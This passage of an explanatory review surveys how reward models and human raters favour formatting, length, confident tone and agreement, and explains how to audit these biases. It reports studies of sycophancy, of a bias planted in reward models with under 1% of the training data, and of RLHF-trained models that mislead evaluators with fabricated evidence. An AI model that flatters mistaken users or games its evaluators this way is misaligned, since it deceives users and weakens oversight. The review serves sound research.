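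In about 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, bold type appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones, and lists appeared in 38.8% and 31.7%. When GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval answers from 258 language models, bold type appeared in 42.8% of preferred answers and 16.8% of rejected ones, and lists in 61.7% and 50.0%. Differences for the other patterns were smaller. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both people and GPT-4 favor bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, that GPT-4's preference is typically stronger, and that only GPT-4 favors emojis and links.

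These counts cannot separate formatting from quality, because people never saw two versions of an answer that differed only in format. Better language models may use more bold type. The two judges also saw different answers, which weakens the comparison between them. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) removes part of the first problem by adjusting for which chatbot wrote each answer, using 137,113 votes from a French arena. With the other formatting features held constant as well, one standard deviation more bold type is associated with 19% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into 54% to 46%. The increase for lists is 6.6%. When each feature is fitted alone, the increases are larger, at 27% for bold type and 16.8% for lists, because answers with lists often contain bold type as well.

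People appear to like formatting, but only modestly, and on some other cues they lean the opposite way from trained models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies cues that include wordiness and vague claims. The average correlation between these cues and preference was +0.36 for trained models and −0.12 for people.

Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-4 and six other judges with matched pairs of answers. For each pattern, they collected 200 answers that contained it and made a second version of each with the pattern removed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the version with the pattern, counting ties as half. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic are language models that compare two answers directly, while the other three judges in the table are reward models that score each answer.

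| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |

With 200 pairs, figures between about 43% and 57% are compatible with no preference. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic favored every pattern. The only preferences all three reward models shared were for bold type and against exclamation marks. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately before combining them, was neutral on lists but strongly favored bold. OffsetBias is FsfairX with further training to reduce other biases, and that training strengthened its preference for lists.

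These percentages measure how often the version with the cue scores higher, not how much the cue adds to its score. If a reward model adds 0.01 points for bold type and the two versions are otherwise identical, the bold version wins every time. FsfairX could reach 95.5% with a bonus too small to outweigh any noticeable difference in quality. An auditor should therefore report the average score gap alongside the win rate.

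FsfairX's preferences also follow its training data closely. In that dataset, bold type, lists, links and an affirmative tone were more common in preferred answers, while emojis and exclamation marks were more common in rejected ones, and FsfairX's preferences ran in the same direction on all six. Some of the differences in the data were tiny. Exclamation marks appeared in 15.4% of preferred answers and 15.9% of rejected ones, yet FsfairX favored the version with exclamation marks in only 28.5% of matched pairs. Not every model follows its training data this way. Zephyr, a language model that Zhang and colleagues also tested as a judge, favored exclamation marks in 72% of pairs, although they were slightly more common in the rejected answers of its training data.

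### Less than 1% of the training data

To show cause and effect, Zhang and colleagues added a formatting bias to training data. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labeled by GPT-4, and deleted every sample that contained bold type or a list. They then added a small number of pairs whose responses differed only in this formatting, always labeling the formatted response as better, and trained reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

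| Share of added pairs | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The added data amounts to at most about 100 pairs at 0.14% and about 500 at 0.70%. For lists, the smallest dose produced most of the effect. Doubling the largest dose to 1.40% raised the preference for lists only to 79.5%.

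The design makes the bias unusually easy to learn. The two answers in each added pair differ only in the pattern, so the reward model can reduce its loss on those pairs only by scoring the pattern higher. The pattern never appears in the rest of the data, so no other pair counteracts the bias. Ordinary datasets contain bold type in both preferred and rejected answers, which should weaken the effect of a few hundred biased labels. The experiment shows how little data can be enough, but it does not establish 0.7% as a threshold for real datasets.

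A reward model may also need few examples because it starts from a language model that already recognizes formatting. *SteerRM* (2026) examined reward models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. It found formatting features in the early layers, and the same features worked across several reward models. One responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text, both in property listings and in an article about a company's staff. If such a feature already exists, training only has to give it a positive weight. This could also explain the slight preference for bold type, barely distinguishable from chance, in the reward model whose preference pairs contained none.

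### The writing style of particular language models

Reward models may also respond to cues that are harder to count than asterisks. Fein and colleagues asked whether scores depend on how closely an answer resembles the writing of a particular language model. For each of ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, they measured how predictable an answer was by its average log-probability per byte, then subtracted the median for the other nine models. They subtracted the median because simple, common phrasing is predictable to every model. For example, if an answer has an average log-probability of −0.50 under one Qwen model and a median of −0.60 under the other nine, the difference of +0.10 means that the text is more typical of that Qwen model than of the others.

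The researchers applied this measure to 4,800 answers that 24 language models had written to real users' prompts, and correlated the results with scores from the same five reward models. Averaged over the ten styles, the absolute correlations were 0.08 to 0.12, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. Some individual correlations were much larger. For the smallest Skywork model, closeness to the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correlated with reward at +0.37, or about 14% of the variation. DeBERTa's scores correlated at −0.23 with closeness to Gemma-2-9B's style.

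The detailed figures give little support to the idea that reward models favor the style of the language model they were built on. All five reward models, including those built on Llama, favored the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Skywork-Qwen-8B, built on Qwen3-8B, had a correlation of only +0.06 with its own base model's style and +0.17 with that of Llama-3.1-8B. Fein and colleagues point to public preference datasets as a possible source of these preferences, since answers from these model families are common in them. A reward model trained on such data could learn to favor the phrasing most common among preferred answers.

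Text resembling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also have been better on average, or more common on prompts that receive high scores. The correlations persisted when the researchers changed the unit of text, the type of correlation and the set of comparison models, but none of these checks holds quality fixed or removes differences between prompts. Matched pairs would be more convincing evidence, and an auditor could create them by having several language models restate the same answer in their own words, then check that the content stayed the same and see whether the scores still differ.

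## Confidence, hedging and agreement in reward scores

An auditor can count words or asterisks without knowing whether an answer is correct, but needs to know this to judge confidence and agreement. A confident tone is a fault only if the answer is likely to be wrong, and agreeing with the user is a fault only if the user is mistaken.

### Tone, stated confidence and accuracy

"The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Canberra" differ in tone. "Canberra. Confidence: 9 out of 10" adds a stated confidence level. These differences don't affect accuracy, since all three answers would be wrong if they said "Sydney" instead.

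A language model's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time.

Stated confidence is easier to check, because you can compare it with how often the answers are right. Confidence that matches accuracy is called calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 80 of them and gets 60 of those right, which is 75%. It states 50% confidence on the other 20 and gets 10 right. The first group is overconfident by 15 points and the second is calibrated. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers, so here it is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12.

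A model that got the same 70 answers right and stated 70% confidence every time would have a calibration error of 0, but a user couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to double-check. Researchers therefore often also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.60 for the first model and 0.50 for the second, which is the same as guessing.

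### When a confident answer deserves a higher score

A language model should sound sure when it is sure, because a needless hedge leads the user to check an answer that was right. How sure it needs to be depends on how much harm an error would do. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) scores a correct answer +1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model with probability p of being right scores p − λ(1 − p) on average if it answers, which is better than saying "I don't know" only if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, which the paper suggests for homework help, the threshold is 50%. With λ = 100, for medical diagnosis, it is 99%. A model that is 95% sure should therefore answer the homework question but decline to make the diagnosis.

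By the same logic, a reward model should reward confidence when the answer is right and penalize it when the answer is wrong. A fixed bonus for confident wording applies in both cases, so it rewards bluffing.

Scoring hedged answers lower is partly justified when a reward model can't check the answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the odds of being wrong were about two and a half times as high for hedged answers as for unhedged ones. Raters who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hedged answers more often, and a reward model could learn from their labels to penalize the hedge itself. Raters may also like confidence for its own sake, which would strengthen the effect.

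### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models treat hedging sensibly. Their hedge was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the blunt version was "The answer is". They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the four possible combinations in this order:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

The hedge should lower a correct answer's score and raise a wrong answer's score, but it should never make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. The researchers tested the same five reward models as in their length test on four sets of questions covering grade-school math, general knowledge and reasoning. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the four sets.

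| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats blunt wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats blunt wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

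All five reward models preferred blunt wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and three of the five then chose the blunt wrong answer more often than the hedged correct one. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but only because it was already close to chance.

Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for blunt answers barely depended on whether it could answer the question, which makes the preference harder to defend. Fein and colleagues compared blunt and hedged versions of the same correct answer on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The model preferred the blunt version for 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it ranked incorrectly.

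AllenAI's model was an exception on PlausibleQA, a dataset whose wrong answers are chosen to be believable. There it scored the blunt version higher for 84.6% of the questions it ranked correctly but only 23.5% of the others, and it scored hedged wrong answers above blunt ones 62.6% of the time. It heavily favored blunt wrong answers on the other three datasets, so an auditor who tested only PlausibleQA would have missed that bias.

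A weakness of the test is that it uses only one hedge. The hedged version is also seven words longer and written in the first person. Length is an unlikely explanation, since ordinary variation in length barely affects the four newer models' scores on math problems. But a reward model might penalize this opening more than a specific caveat such as "this depends on which edition you have", and testing several differently worded hedges would show whether it does.

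### Stated confidence levels

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the effect of a number instead of a phrase. They took the labeled pairs in RewardBench and added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10. Then they appended "Confidence:" and a random number to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They compared four conditions:

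- the original pairs, with no confidence scores;
- the better answer with low confidence against the worse answer with high confidence;
- the better answer with high confidence against the same answer with low confidence;
- the worse answer with high confidence against the same answer with low confidence.

The main test used the reward model ArmoRM and a language model trained by direct preference optimization, which can also serve as a judge. Both were good at telling better answers from worse ones in the original pairs. When the worse answer had the high confidence score, both chose it much more often. When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence scores, both models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was the better or worse one in its original pair. Only the result for worse answers is clearly a fault, because a good answer arguably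 should come with high confidence. Other reward models showed the same bias to varying degrees, and it was weaker without the instruction asking for a confidence score.

Leng and colleagues also trained language models with such rewards. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
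|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| The same, with a recalibrated reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO with adjusted rewards | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

The paper describes ordinary PPO as harming calibration, but in this setting the calibration error fell on four of the six datasets. The clearer damage is in the third row, where a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. For a model that is overconfident at every level, accuracy and calibration error add up to its average stated confidence. By that arithmetic the Llama model's average confidence was about 93% before training, 94% after ordinary PPO and 99.7% after PPO with confidence scores. The AUC fell to 0.51, so its confidence no longer carried any useful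 information. This pattern makes sense, because a reward model's taste for high numbers can shape a policy only if the policy's answers contain numbers. (Other pressures can raise stated confidence too: Lamparth and colleagues saw it rise when they penalized length.)

The last two rows are Leng and colleagues' fixes. In the first, they trained the reward model further on pairs of identical answers, teaching it to prefer high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone. It scores the answer with the confidence statement removed, giving r̂, and then computes

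r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r̄ is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer one point above average with a stated confidence of 0.9 gains 0.8 points, and an answer one point below average with the same confidence loses 0.8.

Both fixes use preference as a stand-in for correctness. A chosen answer may still be wrong, and the first fix would then teach the reward model to favor high confidence in it. Neither fix had much effect on math problems that the Llama model had to answer without showing its work. Accuracy on those problems was between 10% and 12%, and the calibration error stayed above 0.80.

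Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models had odd preferences for particular numbers. For each question, they recorded which level earned the correct answer the highest reward, then correlated that level with whether the reward model had ranked the answers correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI's model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Skywork-Qwen models and 0.00 for DeBERTa. Skywork-Llama-8B did best on this test but was one of the two models that most penalized hedged wrong answers, so an audit of stated confidence can't replace an audit of tone.

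### Agreement with the user

Agreement differs from the other cues because it depends on the prompt as well as the answer. For example, "Yes, that's right" is a good reply to a user who gives the date of a battle only if the date is correct. Editing the answer alone, as in an ordinary matched pair, can't show whether it agrees because the user is right or just because the user expressed an opinion. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, therefore remove the user's opinion from the prompt and generate new answers to the same request. They score the original answer as more sycophantic the more its substance differs from that of the new answers.

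Fein and colleagues also added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 12" to the prompt. They kept only questions that the reward model had ranked correctly without this suggestion, so there was no good reason for it to favor a mistaken user's answer. The table shows how often each reward model favored the user's answer, which ideally would be 0% when the user is wrong and 100% when the user is right.

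| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

DeBERTa agreed about equally often with right and wrong users. The newer models took correctness into account, but even the best of them agreed with a mistaken user on nearly a quarter of the questions whose answers it had ranked correctly on its own.

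### Why a simple correction works less well for agreement

Fein and colleagues tried to remove several biases from a reward model by deleting a single direction in its internal activity for each one, such as the direction that separates long answers from short ones. For agreement, this roughly amounts to subtracting the same penalty from every answer that agrees with the user. Suppose a reward model scores an agreeing answer above a disagreeing one by a points when the user is right and by b points when the user is wrong. A penalty of c points ranks the answers correctly in both cases only if a > c > b. If a is 2.0 and b is 0.5, a penalty of 1 point works. If a is 0.4 on a hard question and b is 0.6 on an easy one, no single penalty works for both.

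The results fit this account. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the correction cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with users who were wrong from 36.5% to 16.0%. It also cut agreement with users who were right from 57.0% to 16.8% on questions that the reward model had originally ranked incorrectly, where a correct suggestion would have helped. For AllenAI's model on grade-school math, the correction raised agreement with users who were wrong from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowered agreement with users who were right from 96.3% to 27.6%.

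Length is easier to correct for than agreement because whether an answer is verbose doesn't depend on what the user believes. A linear classifier could separate verbose from concise answers almost perfectly using some of the reward models' internal activity. Its AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77 when separating agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. A correction has to make this distinction if it is to treat the two cases differently.

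In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a penalty that applies only to prompts where the user's belief is false. They prove it is the smallest change to the reward that prevents training from increasing agreement with those beliefs. The penalty needs one detector for false beliefs and another for agreement, and they warn that a policy may learn to exploit the agreement detector's mistakes. They have not tested the penalty in training.

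### Does preference training amplify agreement?

Shapira and colleagues also explain when optimization makes the problem worse. The ideal KL-penalized policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Suppose a language model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and the average factor for those answers is twice that for answers that correct the user. After training, the share of agreeing answers is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. If the average factor for agreeing answers is half that for corrections, the share falls to 11%. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 2% even with the doubled factor, so optimization adds little agreement when the starting model already answers accurately.

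To test whether public reward models favor agreement, researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts in which the user expressed a false belief. The models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The net effect of optimization therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the reward model.

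This may explain why *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training amplified sycophancy so little overall. The study measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open language models, using three benchmarks. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. One of the largest later increases came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, when OLMo 3's score on questions of opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

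These results don't contradict the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. The three models' developers used direct preference optimization or a similar method, so the study did not test optimization against a separate reward model. Shapira and colleagues did compare a PPO-trained model with its earlier version, and found the PPO model more sycophantic. Still, an auditor who finds a sycophantic policy should test the version that preceded preference training before attributing the sycophancy to the reward.

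Preference labels seem to favor agreement only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when such data favors agreement for good reasons, it can still teach a reward model to reward agreement itself. The model would then be misassigning credit without any bias in the raters.

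AI raters can add a bias of their own. Gaebler and colleagues had three language models rank answers by written principles that discourage sycophancy. Gemma's rankings still implied a positive weight on sycophancy, while the weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO on scores from an AI judge, whose grading instructions either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points relative to suppressing them. The researchers had chosen the values because they seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. Values chosen at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

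## What raters themselves reward

When a reward model favors a cue, the raters may have favored it first, so an auditor needs to test the raters too. Their judgments include both preferences and beliefs about whether an answer is correct. A preference for numbered steps can't be mistaken, but a rater who believes an answer because it sounds confident can be wrong, and someone with more time or knowledge can show the error.

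### Testing raters directly

Matched pairs can test human raters as well as reward models. The auditor shows raters both versions of an answer, varies which one comes first, and mixes in ordinary pairs to make the purpose of the test less obvious. If raters choose the version with the cue in 240 of 400 pairs, the share is 60%, give or take about 5 points, and the cue weight is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

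When two answers are identical except for bold text, people may pick the bold one only because they have nothing else to go on, so it is worth adding pairs in which one answer is clearly better. The cue should be on the better answer in half of these pairs and on the worse answer in the other half. The auditor can give the pairs to one group that works at the usual speed and another that has plenty of time or expert knowledge. The table shows invented results, with discriminability and cue weight calculated from log-odds much as for RM-Bench.

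| Raters | Correct when the better answer has the cue | Correct when the worse answer has the cue | Discriminability | Cue weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 85% | 65% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Careful | 90% | 84% | 1.9 | 0.3 |

Here the cue weight falls by about half when raters take more care, which suggests that the hurried raters were partly using the cue as a shortcut. An unchanged weight would suggest that raters like the cue itself, or that even the careful raters could not avoid being influenced by it.

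An auditor who has only existing labels can use a regression instead:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q(A) − q(B) + w[c(A) − c(B)]),

where q is a measure of quality, c is the amount of the cue and w is the cue weight. The estimate of w is only as good as the measure of quality, because any quality that q misses and that goes along with the cue ends up in w. The raters' own opinions of quality make a poor q, since the cue may have influenced those as well.

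### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo show how strong that influence can be. They had language models answer in a style that was normal, cautious and uncertain, or authoritative. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia and mark whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a sample of about 60 answers per style themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

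| Style | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As answers became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. The crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of that rate for authoritative ones.

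The samples are small enough that the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance, and the researchers concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the figures contain no evidence that the authoritative answers deserved the crowdworkers' greater trust.

Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. In a separate regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. However, the crowdworkers who marked the errors probably missed most of them, which would make errors look less important to raters than they are.

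Crowdworkers also had trouble judging one quality at a time. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements, yet crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. A regression that uses crowdworkers' accuracy ratings to control for quality would therefore understate the effect of any cue that also changes those ratings.

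### Longer explanations and trust

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of a language model's explanations independently of the accuracy of its answers. The model first chose its answer to each question, then presented it with a long explanation, a short one or none, opening with a statement that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The study asked 179 people, each of whom saw only one version of any question, to estimate the probability that the answers were correct. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" had about nine.

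People trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and trusted answers with short explanations more than answers with none. The Bayes factor for the first difference was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if the difference was real as if there was none. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.50 is guessing. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78.

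The participants estimated accuracy rather than choosing between two answers, so the experiment doesn't measure preference labels directly. A rater who wants correctness would presumably still prefer the answer that seems more likely to be correct. Most participants also lacked specialist knowledge of the topics, whereas an expert might use a long explanation to find the mistake in it.

The wording of the opening had an even clearer effect, but that is not necessarily a flaw in the raters, because trusting "I am sure" is sensible if the model uses the phrase mainly when its answer is right. When Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

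### Estimating style preferences from votes

Chatbot Arena provides far more human choices than any experiment, but its users compare answers that differ in many ways at once. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tries to separate style from quality by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

P(A wins) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ · z).

Each chatbot has a strength β, which serves as the control for quality. The vector z contains the differences in style, and γ contains their weights. For length, the difference is

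(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then normalizes. Before normalization, answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. The table shows the weights from August 2024.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
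| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalization means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, one standard deviation of extra length raises the odds of winning by 28%, enough to move an even chance from 50% to 56%. One standard deviation more lists raises the odds by only 3%. The effect of lists appears more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. With all four style controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

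The main weakness is that β measures a chatbot's average strength, not the quality of a particular answer. If a chatbot writes more when it knows a subject well, its longer answers will win more often, and the regression will attribute those wins to length. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

More recent voters also favored longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a chat service whose users occasionally compare two answers during ordinary conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These are raw win rates, so they include any real advantage of the chatbots that write more. Most of the users (88.6%) had a college degree.

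With length and formatting held constant, users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate waiting with careful thought, or that an unmeasured difference between the answers could be responsible. A reward model that sees only text could absorb this preference only by learning to reward features of the text that are typical of slower chatbots.

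The list of cues needs updating as chatbots change. Arena's researchers later developed a control for sentiment. Chen, Chiang and colleagues introduce it in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, noting that newer models appear more emotionally expressive. Auditors can run this kind of regression on their own data with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, an open-source package that supports extra features such as style. To use chatbot strength as the control for quality, they need to know which model wrote each answer.

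### Finding cues that nobody listed

A regression can only test the cues that someone thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds candidates automatically:

1. Convert both answers in each pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to break these differences into 32 features, with about four active in any one pair.
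3. Have a language model read five pairs in which a feature is strong and describe what distinguishes the answers. Keep the description only if it also fits new pairs.
4. Regress the raters' choices on each feature, with the difference in length held constant.

They applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the results.

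| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM (often about contentious topics) | Asserts a definitive opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
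| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

These raters preferred answers that did not mention sustainability, a pattern few auditors would have thought to test for. Movva and colleagues read the answers and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so the raters were right to prefer answers without it. The raters do not seem hostile to the subject, since 75% of them place themselves in the political center or on the left. But a reward model could learn from their choices to penalize the topic even where it matters.

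The features capture much, but not all, of what raters responded to. They predicted raters' choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. When annotators explained their choices in writing, the explanation matched an active feature 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not cause raters' choices. The 19 points for Markdown look large next to LMSYS's small weights for lists, headers and bold type. This may be because the two studies use different prompts and scales. Movva and colleagues also adjust for length but not for which chatbot wrote the answer, so they may count some of the better chatbots' advantage as a preference for Markdown. Their method cannot detect a preference for a feature that never differs between the two answers in a pair. The results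 are best treated as a list of cues to test with matched pairs.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses preference data into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI did.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Raters can make more mistakes once a policy has trained on an imperfect reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was correct, with the model's argument for one of them to help. The correct answers about the passages came from people who had no time limit.

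The table compares evaluations before and after PPO training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
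| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the outputs hardly any more accurate. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the evaluators' mistakes, because they earned more for correct judgments and spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs. The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and cited more believable evidence, some of it made up. Even before training, evaluators misjudged 41% to 43% of the passage questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

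In 2025, other researchers examined the code and found that the training on passages had been unrealistic. The reward models scored the arguments without seeing the passage, and the policy saw only the beginning, which was too little to answer about 88% of the questions. Neither had much chance of learning to favor correct answers, so the policy could earn reward mainly by sounding convincing.

The critics reran the experiment with the general reward model, full passages, a newer language model and prompts to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy's accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person without time to read it, and that cutting long inputs is common in practice.

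The critique undermines the claim that the passage results show what standard preference training does. It doesn't overturn the results with people, which the critics did not try to repeat. Human evaluators who were trying to be right accepted far more wrong answers after a policy had trained on a reward that could not check correctness. The programming result also stands, since the critics did not rerun that experiment, but it is less certain because roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

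### AI raters

AI raters share many of these preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually favored formatting more than people did, and their data show the same for length. On average, the answers people preferred in Chatbot Arena were 20% longer than those they rejected, and the answers GPT-4 preferred in AlpacaEval were 36% longer. Exclamation marks were an exception. They appeared in 18.5% of the answers people preferred and 15.8% of those they rejected, a wider gap than GPT-4's 23.3% and 21.8%.

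The instructions given to raters may matter as much as who the raters are. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 graded each answer separately on four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average grade counted as better. The preferred answers were only 13% longer than the rejected ones and had slightly fewer exclamation marks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that grading each quality separately reduces the influence of style. Hosking and colleagues found something similar in human raters. Their overall scores were more closely related to errors when they had first checked for specific errors.

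These comparisons are rough because the datasets contain different answers. A fair comparison would give the same matched pairs to people and to the AI rater. Hu and colleagues came close when they had both judge the same detailed and brief answers, and the people and the AI largely agreed. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its figures are weak evidence of how large a current model's biases are. An AI rater is easy to audit, though, because it can judge thousands of matched pairs, in both orders, before it labels any training data.

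### Preferences worth keeping

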